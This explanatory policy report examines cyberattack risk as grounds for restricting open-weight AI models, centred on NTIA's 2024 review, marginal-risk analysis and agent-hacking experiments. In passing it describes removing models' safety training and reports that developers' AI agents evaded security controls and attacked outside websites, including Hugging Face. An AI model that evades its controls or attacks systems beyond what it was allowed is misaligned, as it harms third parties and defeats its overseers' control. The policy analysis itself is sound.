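# Cyberattack risk as a reason to restrict AI models: frontier AI laws and open-weight policy reviews, 2023 to 2026

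## Open weights, cyberattacks and the idea of marginal risk

Since 2023, governments have asked whether the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) models will help people break into computer systems justifies limiting who may obtain them. The question came up in a US federal review in 2024, a California bill that the governor vetoed that year, and the European Union's AI Act. It returned in 2026, when the United States applied export controls to two American models and China proposed them for Chinese ones. The question is hardest to settle for models that anyone can download, because many of the usual controls work only while the developer still holds the model.

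### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A trained language model is, in practice, a file containing billions of numbers. These numbers, called weights, hold what the model learned in training and determine how it turns a question into an answer. If a model is closed, its developer keeps the file on its own servers and lets people use the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify the model. People often call these models open source, which usually overstates how open they are. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with guidance from over 100 experts, points out that most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code.

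A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, counts this asymmetry among the defining features of the problem. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual misusers, but it doesn't affect copies that people already have. Some developers bypass hosting sites altogether. In 2023, the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. This example comes from *Background*, a chapter of the 2024 federal review by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA),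 an agency of the US Commerce Department.

The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. A company running a closed service sees the requests coming in, so it can notice a customer who keeps asking for help breaking into systems and shut the account. A downloaded model runs on the user's own machines, which appeals to hospitals and banks because their confidential data stays in-house, and can appeal to attackers because their activity stays private too.

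Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and on a closed service they add filters and monitoring. Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the trained refusals but not the filters or monitoring. They can also change the weights, and a modest amount of further training can weaken or remove the refusals, sometimes without the user intending it. Most people have neither the skill nor the wish to do this deliberately, but Tse and colleagues stress that one capable team can remove a model's refusals and repost it for everyone else. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports a Hugging Face search that returned more than 8,000 models labelled as altered in this way.

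Bengio and colleagues cite research in which leaving dangerous material out of the training data resisted later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training. The model may lose some useful abilities as a result, though. That loss is likely to be large in the cyber case, since breaking software draws on much the same knowledge as writing it.

Closed models are not safe either, because users also persuade them to answer requests they are meant to refuse. NTIA notes that customers can weaken a closed model's safeguards through the fine-tuning services that developers sell. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA hold that "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk", which also depends on the use and on the protections around the model. The largest open models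 need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect the added danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced attackers.

### Where a model can help in an attack

An intrusion takes several steps, and a model helps more with some than with others. Many attacks begin with a phishing message, which tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a malicious file. Models write such messages fluently and cheaply, and Bengio and colleagues judge it very likely that AI contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes between 2024 and 2025.

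The other common way in is through a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something its makers never meant to allow. A flaw is called a zero-day while those who could fix it do not know about it, and a one-day once it has been disclosed but not everyone has installed the fix. Finding flaws is one of the things models do best. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one system working without human help found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and some they had not.

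A flaw is of little use to an attacker without an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. With a one-day, a flaw that has already been disclosed, the attacker needs a working exploit before the flaw is repaired. A model that speeds up writing the exploit therefore helps the attacker even if it finds no new flaws. Bengio and colleagues report that government-linked groups have used AI to analyse disclosed flaws and to write code for hacking tools.

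After entering a network, the attacker has to move from the first machine to the valuable ones, keep access, and steal or destroy something. This takes a long sequence of dependent steps, and models were bad at it for longer. They lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from simple errors. In November 2025 one developer reported an intruder who had automated 80–90% of the effort and stepped in only at critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that no one had reported an AI system conducting a real attack from end to end. But over the following summer Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading US developers of closed models, reported that their own models had evaded security controls and attacked outside websites (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, 2026).

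Policy documents use the term "offensive cyber capability" for the ability to find flaws, write working exploits and carry out steps of an intrusion. The name is a little misleading, because defenders also have to find a flaw before they can repair it, and they often write an exploit to prove that it is real. Nobody has a reliable way to tell from a request alone whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models for its investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models treated its analysis as an attack (CBS News).

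So restricting this skill affects both attackers and defenders, and the balance between them depends on how quickly each can adopt new tools. Hospitals and power companies, which laws class as critical infrastructure because their failure would endanger the public, can rarely do so quickly. Bengio and colleagues observe that defenders in such sectors wait for quality assurance that AI tools do not yet have, while attackers don't have to.

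### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the extra risk from releasing a model, compared with what attackers can already do with existing tools and other models. Publishing a new open-weight model that writes good exploits may not make anyone less safe if attackers already have something as good. NTIA based its 2024 review on this idea, and Sayash Kapoor and colleagues turned it into a method the same year. Much of the evidence on marginal risk comes from uplift studies, which measure how much more people achieve with a model than similar people do without it.

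The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on what the release is compared with. In a hypothetical case, criminals of modest skill attempt 1,000 break-ins a year, and each success costs the victim $500,000. A developer publishes a capable open-weight model, someone strips its safeguards, and 80 of the year's attempts succeed, causing $40 million in losses. The marginal risk is the difference between that figure and the losses that would have occurred without the release.

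| What the criminals would have had without the release | Successful break-ins | Losses | Marginal risk of the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither AI nor ready-made hacking tools | 10 | $5 million | $35 million |
| Existing hacking tools, no AI | 40 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Hacking tools plus closed models that they manage to misuse | 70 | $35 million | $5 million |

The model and the criminals are the same in every row, yet the answer varies sevenfold. The top row is hard to defend because hacking tools already exist and no law will remove them. The middle row shows how much AI as a whole has added, which is a sensible thing to ask. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes that approach, starting from a world without significant use of AI and calculating what changes when every attacker in a scenario uses AI fully.

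The bottom row is the natural choice for a decision about one release. Bengio and colleagues put the leading open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a comparable closed model has often been on sale for some months when an open model is released. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers, while preparing an open-weight release in 2025, compared the model with both open and closed models already available.

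The bottom row is also the least stable. If closed developers improve their monitoring, so that the criminals succeed 50 times with closed models instead of 70, the marginal risk of the open release rises from $5 million to $15 million, even though the open model is unchanged. Stricter rules for closed models therefore strengthen the case for restricting open ones. Defenders can lower the marginal risk by using the new model to repair flaws. If only 65 attempts then succeed, the release reduces losses by $2.5 million compared with the closed-model baseline, but still adds $12.5 million compared with the baseline of hacking tools alone.

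A deeper difficulty is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose five models come out in turn, each adding ten break-ins to the last total. Each adds only $5 million, but together they add $25 million, more than the criminals took with hacking tools alone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the phrase "boiling frog" for this, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects the practice of judging open-weight releases against earlier ones as a "slippery slope". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the survey by Bengio and colleagues, proposes first setting a level of total risk that society will tolerate, then measuring the increments against it. With a ceiling of $50 million in the invented case, the first three releases would pass and the fourth would not, even though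 each adds the same amount.

Setting that ceiling is a political choice, and the numbers behind it are uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) does a more elaborate version of this calculation, translating the cyber thresholds that AI companies set for themselves into added expected harm per year, and states that every input is its own illustrative estimate. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

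### What a government can do about it

The least restrictive response is to allow or encourage the publication of model weights. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* (2026) defends this position, arguing that open models are not inherently more dangerous than closed ones and that government favouritism between them would do more damage than the models. A second option is monitoring, in which a government tests models as they appear, tracks how people misuse them, and keeps the staff and legal powers to step in later. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* presents these two options alongside a third, restricting the weights.

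Obligations on the developer fall between these options. Disclosure rules require a company to publish its safety plans and test results or report serious incidents, but let it decide whether to release a model. A duty of care goes further, requiring reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and making the company liable if it fails to take them. A contributor to Tech Policy Press (2026) argues for something close to this, calling a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but saying they should not be exempt from duties to reduce risk. Such a duty formally treats open and closed models alike, but it may burden developers who publish weights more, because they could be held responsible for what others do with copies they can't monitor or correct.

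Other measures, here called distribution restriction, limit who may obtain a model or its weights. Staged access is the mildest. Z.AI gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners first, widened access afterwards, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests a more lasting version for the riskiest models, with downloads only for researchers with verified credentials, as medical data banks already do. If the weights are eventually published, staged access only gives time for repairs. That time may still be useful, since in the game-theoretic model of *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a temporary lead for defenders protects better than immediate public release. This is weak evidence, though, because the model's capability estimates came from a panel of language models.

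Under licensing, a developer needs official permission before it supplies a model to certain people. Even with closed models, this can cut off everyone else too. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. Licensing is even harder to reconcile with open weights, because it requires suppliers to know their customers, and a contributor to Just Security concludes that such checks would destroy the core of open access.

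The strictest measure is a ban on publication or export. Ding and Anderson report that China's Ministry of Commerce proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical national infrastructure. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the risk spreads across borders once someone releases weights. This limits any national ban, because a country can bind its own developers and still face the same danger from a model published elsewhere.

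Laws and proposals since 2023 have mixed these measures freely, often under names that hide what they do. Four questions make them comparable.

1. Does the text name cyberattacks as a harm, or does cyber enter only through some broader category of danger?
2. At what threshold does the rule apply? Legislators have used the computing power spent on training, the model's tested abilities, and the amount of damage.
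3. What restriction follows, and does it reach published weights? A rule can cover open-weight developers and still impose nothing that prevents a download.
4. On what evidence did the government act, and against which baseline did it measure the risk?

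## How cyber risk entered policy, and what was known by mid-2024

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, lists cyberattacks among the dangers that bring an AI model under federal scrutiny. It also ordered the review of open weights that NTIA finished in July 2024. NTIA had little evidence on cyber risk to draw on, and most of it appeared in the nine months between the order and the end of the review.

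### The executive order and its review of open weights

The order applied to a new category, the dual-use foundation model. "Foundation model" was already a common term for a large model that people can adapt to many purposes. To count as dual-use, a model had to be "trained on broad data", contain "at least tens of billions of parameters" (roughly, its weights) and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to be a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health and safety (Federal Register, 2023).

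The definition gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or acquire CBRN weapons, evading human control through deception, and making "powerful offensive cyber operations" possible against many kinds of target by automating the work of finding and exploiting flaws. The cyber example is narrower than cyber risk in general. A model that only writes phishing emails would not fit, because it neither finds flaws nor exploits them. The examples were illustrative, so officials could have counted other kinds of attack, but the cyber example requires a model to do both. Experiments published the following spring showed that a model could be good at exploiting flaws and poor at finding them.

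A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using its dangerous abilities. Together with the words "could be easily modified", this meant that both open and closed models were judged by what they could do after someone had removed their safeguards.

The main consequence was a duty to report. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing these models to report to the government on their training runs, on who held the weights and how they protected them, and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance on such tests, companies had to include any results on discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits. Commerce also had to define which models the duty covered, and until it did,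 the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The threshold was lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but there was no lower threshold for cyber risk.

Another provision of section 4.2 directly addressed malicious cyber activity, relying on a national emergency declared over it in 2015. It told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist such activity. The order also supported using AI for cyber defense, and gave the Defense and Homeland Security departments 180 days to complete pilot projects that used AI to find and help fix flaws in government software. None of these measures prevented a company from publishing its model weights.

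Section 4.6 dealt with published weights, which its opening lines said can bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", such as the removal of safeguards. Removing them was already cheap. *BadLlama*, a paper from the day after the order, describes stripping the safety training from a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 model for less than $200 without losing its performance. NTIA's report from the review cites the paper in its *Public Safety* chapter.

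Section 4.6 gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, until late July 2024, to consult the public and report to the president with recommendations. The consultation had to cover the risks of people removing safeguards or fine-tuning a model (training it further for a purpose of their own), the benefits for research, and the voluntary, regulatory and international measures that might manage those risks and benefits. The section doesn't mention cyberattacks. The review covered them only because it concerned dual-use foundation models, and the definition of that term includes them. The order is now defunct, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, but NTIA finished the review while it was in force.

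NTIA opened the consultation on 26 February 2024 and gave the public 30 days to reply. Its notice, the Federal Register's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), contains nine groups of questions, none of which mentions cyberattacks. It quotes the order's definition but stops before the three examples. The closest question is about new ways states or others could use published weights to create security risks, including threats to infrastructure. NTIA then asked how those risks compare with the risks from closed models and from other software and information sources, which are two possible baselines for marginal risk.

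NTIA also asked about restriction, including whether anyone could regain control of weights after their release, whether hosting sites should carry models that fail safety standards, and whether particular people should be denied access. It asked how long an open model usually takes to match a closed one, and whether the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would remain useful.

### Kapoor and colleagues' method

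The day after the notice appeared, 25 researchers released a method for making these comparisons. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) explains how to assess the marginal risk of intentional misuse, where the baseline can be closed models or existing technologies such as web search. Some of the researchers worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, though they did not write on their employers' behalf.

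The method has six steps, and they tried it out on automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws.

1. Identify the threat and the people behind it. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Attackers also had automated tools long before language models. Among them are fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing security.
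3. Describe the defences that already exist. Organisations layer their protections so that one failure does not expose everything, scan their own software, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. The authors knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools of this sort, but it was unclear whether open models were behind them.
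5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Researchers had already used language models to extend a popular fuzzing service, and Google used them to explain what malicious files do. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and will pay to use them. It also assumes that the balance between attack and defence will not change dramatically as models improve.

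Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk of open models for this threat was low. They doubted that keeping a model closed would help much, because it is hard to tell attackers from defenders by their requests. As an illustration, they gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same code containing a recently disclosed flaw. Both models spotted it, though one example can't show that they were equally capable.

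The method did not always support openness. Applying it to sexual images of real people made without their consent showed considerable marginal risk, because open models let non-experts produce images of a specific person and there had already been victims.

The "low" verdict on cyber risk covered only one threat, and the paper noted that malware creation needs a separate analysis. The verdict also relied a good deal on the absence of known cases, which is weak evidence because developers see so little of how people use downloaded models. Most of the disagreement is probably about the last assumption, that better models will not upset the balance between attack and defence. Someone who expects them to upset it can accept the other steps and still reject the verdict for models released a year or two later.

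Kapoor and colleagues found the research insufficient to characterise marginal risk for any kind of misuse they considered. They examined seven earlier studies, one for each kind, and judged six incomplete. For cyber they chose a 2023 paper by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had warned about releasing the most capable models. It described the creation of malware in very broad terms, without identifying who would do it or how common such attacks already were. It also didn't compare open models with closed ones or with what is on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the paper had not shown that openness made things worse, but they did not take this as proof that its warning was mistaken.

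They also noted that their method doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits or consider the downsides of withholding a model, so it cannot by itself determine whether a developer should publish. They advised governments to fund independent research first and, if the marginal risk proved significant, to consider further measures such as strengthening the likely targets. They warned that open developers would find it difficult or impossible to take legal responsibility for what others do with their models.

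### Two experiments with hacking agents

The most concrete evidence came from tests of language-model agents by a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. An agent is a model that can use tools such as a web browser or terminal, observe the results and choose its next action without human guidance.

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, built 15 websites isolated from the internet, each with a known type of vulnerability. They rated the vulnerabilities from easy to hard and did not tell the agent which vulnerability a site had. Each model had five attempts at each site, of up to ten minutes each. They counted a single successful attempt as a success, reasoning that a real attacker needs to succeed only once.

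OpenAI's GPT-4, a closed model, broke into 11 of the 15 sites, including two of the five that the researchers rated hard. It succeeded in 42.7% of individual attempts. GPT-3.5, an older closed model, broke into one site. The eight open models tested, including versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral, broke into none. The abstract reports that GPT-4 could also find vulnerabilities in live websites.

The researchers gave GPT-4 six public documents about web hacking and a detailed set of instructions, and without these its success rate fell to 13%. They did not release either, for safety reasons. A later revision of *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), a study of similar agents, notes that the group also did not release the documents it used in a follow-up on zero-day flaws. Withholding these materials was prudent, but it made the results harder for others to check. The follow-up tested only GPT-4, so it provided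 no evidence about open models.

The second experiment, in April 2024, used flaws in real software. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, collected 15 one-day vulnerabilities, 14 of them from the public CVE catalogue. The affected software included website tools and Python packages. Eight of the flaws were rated high or critical in severity. Eleven became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was unlikely to be just repeating what it had read about them.

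Given the published description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five attempts, and 40% of its individual attempts succeeded. It exploited nine of the 11 newer flaws. GPT-3.5 and the same eight open models exploited no flaws. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 correctly identified the flaw in a third of cases but exploited only one (7%).

| Test | GPT-4 (closed) | GPT-3.5 (closed) | Eight open models |
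|---|---|---|---|
| 15 sandboxed websites, flaw not described | 11 | 1 | 0 for each model |
| 15 one-day flaws, with the published description | 13 | 0 | 0 for each model |
| 15 one-day flaws, without the description | 1 | not tested | not tested |

The strongest model in the experiment, GPT-4, depended heavily on someone else having found and described the flaw. The order's cyber example requires both discovery and exploitation, and GPT-4 managed only exploitation on real software. This was reassuring about zero-days, since an attacker has no description of an unknown flaw to give the model, but less so about one-days, because anyone can read the catalogue of known flaws. The researchers roughly estimated that a successful exploit cost $8.80, against about $25 for a human expert.

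The zeros for open models were the most relevant result for NTIA's review. They suggest that publishing those eight models had not given attackers an autonomous hacking tool, at least not one that these tests could detect. However, the researchers ran the versions that the makers had released, through a hosting service, and did not report training any of them further for hacking. They also described the open models as much worse at using tools. The order's definition covers models that people could easily modify, and a zero for an unmodified model is weak evidence of what a modified one could do. The tests also covered only models available at the time. If an open model later reached GPT-4's level, its users would have similar abilities without an account that OpenAI could close. That made NTIA's question about the delay between closed and open models important, and open models have since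 improved greatly at cyber tasks.

GPT-4 did all this through the interface that OpenAI sold to its customers, so keeping its weights private was not enough to prevent it. OpenAI could still have noticed and cut off a malicious user, but the experiments did not test whether it would.

Neither experiment measured uplift, because no people took part. The results don't show how much faster GPT-4 would make a skilled intruder, who can already exploit many disclosed flaws, or whether it would let a beginner do the same. Fang and colleagues compared their agent with two free security tools, Metasploit and the scanner ZAP, which also scored zero. This was a weak baseline for what attackers already had, because the team could not run the tools on several of the flaws and acknowledged that they are not designed to exploit flaws on their own. A direct test of marginal risk would have had similar people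 attempt the same intrusions, some with an open model, some with a closed one and some with ordinary hacking tools.

### A British assessment and a report of criminal use

Governments also had intelligence assessments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on digital threats, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* on 24 January 2024. In the passages quoted by NTIA, the NCSC expected that finding and exploiting vulnerabilities would still depend on human expertise in the near term. It said any limited uplift from AI "will highly likely be restricted to existing threat actors that are already capable". It also saw "a realistic possibility" that shortages of expertise, equipment, time and money would matter less as more sophisticated models spread and more people used them. It described the effect of AI as uneven, both in who was using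 it and in how much it helped. NTIA relied on this assessment when it suggested that, in the near term, open weights might help most with phishing and other ways of deceiving people.

The NCSC's prediction and the Illinois experiments are more compatible than they seem. GPT-4 needed the published description, the supporting documents and a program, written by a person, that connected it to its tools. In the one-day experiment that program was only 91 lines long, so writing it took some skill, but not an elite hacker's.

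An assessment like this combines information that outsiders may never see, which strengthens it but also prevents them from checking it. The quoted passages are forecasts about AI in general and do not separate open models from closed ones. They could support a concern about the spread of capable models, but they do not show that publishing weights caused the harm.

In February 2024 the technology news site ZDNet reported a finding by CrowdStrike, a US security company, that criminals were using Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published, to help steal login details. Unlike the experiments, this was a real case of criminals using an open model. NTIA cites the report twice, with different degrees of confidence. In the main text it says Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers download employees' credentials, while in a footnote it says the model "has already helped" them design the tools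 for doing so.

Even if the more confident version is right, the attackers might still have succeeded with a closed model, with existing malware or by writing the tools themselves. They may have chosen Llama 2 because nobody could watch them use it, or because it was free. A single case also doesn't show how common such cases are.

The case did not contradict Kapoor and colleagues, who had looked for attackers automating the discovery of vulnerabilities, not making tools that steal passwords. Making such a tool also falls outside the cyber example in the executive order, unless the tool finds and exploits flaws. The case does show that the category Kapoor and colleagues used left out at least one way criminals were already using open models. In its July report, NTIA described the marginal cyber risk of open weights as unclear and likely to vary with the type of attack and the attacker's skill.

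## The NTIA report of July 2024

NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on 30 July 2024, nine months after the executive order. It had received 332 comments and held two public events. The report advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time" and to monitor their risks instead. It examined two risks to public safety, cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and its discussion of cyberattacks is little more than a page long.

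### What counted as marginal

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. First, publishing the weights had to create more risk than a closed model would. Second, the risk had to exceed that already posed by other technology, such as search engines, or by AI models too small to meet the executive order's definition. Third, when the question was whether to restrict weights, the risk had to come from future releases and exceed that of open models already in circulation, since nobody can recall those.

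NTIA acknowledged that it was difficult to assess risks meeting all three conditions with the evidence it had. The last condition also has a "boiling frog" problem, because each release raises the baseline for the next. NTIA warned that it is not wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist, but it did not suggest how much total risk would be too much.

NTIA left out models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B, which falls below that line, beats the much larger Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. The size condition could therefore exclude a model more capable than one the review covered.

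### The cyber passage and its footnotes

NTIA began with how easily people can modify open models. Adapting one takes far fewer resources than training a new one, and may be more practical than bypassing the safeguards on a closed model. NTIA then listed several forms of attack, but most of the sources it cited are not about open models.

| What NTIA suggested about open models | What it cited | What the source covers |
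|---|---|---|
| Further training on cyber tasks could help attackers | Fang and colleagues' test on one-day flaws | No such training reported; the open models exploited nothing |
| Attackers could clone voices and generate phishing emails | An online book on the state of open-source AI | Open-source AI in general |
| Attackers could automate finding and exploiting flaws | Fang and colleagues' test on websites, the NCSC's forecast and ZDNet's story on Llama 2 | A closed model's successes, AI in general, and one case of stealing login details |
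| Attackers could generate malware | ZDNet's story on Llama 2 | One reported case of criminals using an open model |
| Phishing may gain the most in the near term | The NCSC's forecast | AI in general |

Only the ZDNet story describes criminals using an open model, and NTIA used it to support two different claims. In the main text, NTIA offers the case as an example of malware. The more confidently worded footnote supports a sentence about finding and exploiting software flaws, which the criminals were not reported to have done.

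In the same footnote, NTIA reports that language models can hack websites without human feedback, and correctly attributes this to closed models. It does not mention that the eight open models in that experiment broke into none of the sites. This was some of the most direct evidence available about open weights, and it supported NTIA's own advice. The closed-model results still matter for forecasting, because NTIA expected open models to show similar abilities within months or years, but they do not measure how much open weights were adding to cyberattack risk in 2024.

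NTIA called the marginal cyber risk unclear but gave several reasons to doubt that it was large. One was that attack tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, so AI models might only be continuing that trend. NTIA gave no source for this.

NTIA's suggestion that open weights might help attackers most with phishing in the near term relies on a forecast about AI in general. The suggestion may overstate what open weights add, because a request for a phishing email can look like a request for an ordinary business email, which closed services will also have trouble spotting. NTIA's list of remedies that don't restrict model weights includes better filters against targeted phishing emails.

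NTIA also observed that attackers can already find vulnerability detectors and kits such as Metasploit online for free. This argument is strongest for attacks the kits can already carry out. If an open model could match GPT-4's success at exploiting one-day vulnerabilities, the free kits would no longer show that open models add little risk.

Citing Kapoor and colleagues, NTIA added that hackers may not want to spend time and money updating their methods to use open models. Some had already adapted their methods to closed ones. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in cyber operations, and that it could not have done so if the weights had been public. In its chapter on geopolitics, NTIA drew a different lesson from this case, that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available.

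Both points seem right. Keeping its weights closed let OpenAI find these groups and cut off their access, though it did not stop them from getting access in the first place. How much cutting them off achieved depends on whether they could switch to an open model that was nearly as good. For autonomous hacking, the experiments of early 2024 suggest they could not.

### Comparison with CBRN weapons

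NTIA was more definite about CBRN weapons. It stated that no current model, open or closed, offered help with CBRN tasks beyond what was already on the internet. In a footnote, it named one possible exception, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It also cautioned that earlier evaluations, such as the research organisation RAND's red-team study of biological attacks, may not have covered every open model.

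NTIA's other reason for calm about CBRN was that someone who knows how to design a pathogen still needs expertise and laboratory equipment to produce it, and the law restricts such weapons. A hacker faces no comparable obstacle, since working exploit code is most of what an attack needs. This comparison, which NTIA did not make, suggests that advice from a model could lead to harm more quickly in the cyber case.

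Even so, biological risk influenced the policy chapters more than cyber risk did. NTIA said that sufficiently capable biological design tools deserved discussion whatever their size, and made no such exception for hacking models. Its concrete example in the case for restricting weights was models trained on biological data. Cyber risk came up mainly as an objection to doing nothing. NTIA said that if developers shared weights without restriction, models that created new cyber threats could reach "foreign nations" and "amateur technologists", and the government might have to spend more on cyber defence.

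### Benefits for defenders

NTIA weighed these risks against several defensive benefits. Security teams can fine-tune an open model for their own systems and use sensitive data without sending it to another company. They can also shrink the model to save money. NTIA gave the example of Security-BERT, which detects cyber threats, but acknowledged in a footnote that the model is too small to count as a dual-use foundation model.

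NTIA's larger claim was that any gain in offensive ability can also help defenders. It argued that a model that finds flaws lets defenders repair them at scale, and that testers who imitate attackers need tools as good as the attackers' own. Its support for the point about repairs was weak. The PDF cites a scanning service run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). That service is evidence that scanning is useful, but not that open models improve it. The corresponding note in the web version lists papers on subjects such as fake news and watermarks, apparently because of a numbering error.

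NTIA added that many developers do their most effective cyber defence research internally. If so, open weights matter most to organisations without their own research teams, and these organisations may also be slow to install security patches. NTIA did not try to estimate whether attackers or defenders would gain more, and listed that among the questions it could not answer.

### Why NTIA advised against restriction "at this time"

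Under the most restrictive of the three approaches NTIA considered, the government could ban publication of some weights, control their export, license the firms that receive them, or require developers to widen access in stages. An agency might also review and approve a model's licence before release. These measures could keep dangerous models from criminals and rival states, but they would hinder the outside researchers who inspect models for faults. Investment and talent might move abroad, and the danger would remain if other countries kept publishing weights.

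Several commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech, as some courts had held for source code. NTIA also cited an article in the legal publication Lawfare, which argued that no such general right exists. NTIA mentioned the Export Administration Act as one possible basis for restrictions but did not examine whether the act would be enough.

At the other extreme, the government could leave openness alone or promote it through subsidies and purchasing rules. This would burden developers least, but it would leave the government less able to understand or respond to new risks. NTIA chose a middle course of monitoring models and building the capacity to step in. It acknowledged that this would cost public money, impose obligations on companies and require care with confidential information.

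NTIA advised against restricting weights in the meantime because the evidence of marginal risk was insufficient and because a ban would make better evidence harder to gather, since researchers and regulators learn from open models. The second reason alone would count against a ban at any time. The NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) limited the advice to "currently available systems", so NTIA made no commitment about later models.

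The main difficulty is that a government can lift an unnecessary restriction, but it cannot recall a model's weights after their release. NTIA warned that proof of danger might appear only after developers had released the dangerous models. It proposed using closed models as an early warning.

### Collect, evaluate, act

Collecting evidence meant research, audits and testing, especially of closed models more capable than the best open ones. NTIA expected the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to test leading models before and after release. NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models needed testing before their weights became public, and it wanted the results published as far as possible. For each risk, officials would keep a set of indicators and decide in advance what level of each should prompt a response.

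They would evaluate the evidence by comparing the indicators with those levels. The most important indicator for open weights was the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. NTIA called this the "policymaking runway", because restrictions work best before an ability appears in any open model.

Commenters disagreed about how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, estimated that an open model had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2, while Llama 2 had taken only about eight months to rival GPT-3.5. Meta said that no general estimate was possible. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024), written for the Center for a New American Security,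 a think tank, suggested that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag.

NTIA's review took nine months, about as long as the shortest of these estimates. A government that began a similar review when a closed model reached a worrying capability might finish it just as an open model caught up. The delay is therefore useful only if officials have already settled on thresholds and legal powers.

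GPT-4's success in exploiting one-day flaws was the kind of early warning NTIA had in mind. NTIA cited the paper in its footnotes but set no cyber threshold to compare the result with. It did not say how many exploits, at what cost or by what kind of user, should prompt a response.

The report's one worked example concerns a weapon that requires physical materials. In the template, officials ask how much training someone would need to make the weapon with a model's help, and how easily that person could get the materials. Depending on the answers, possible measures include restricting access to models (both open weights and closed services), restricting the materials, and controlling the fine-tuning of closed models.

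| Source of the materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
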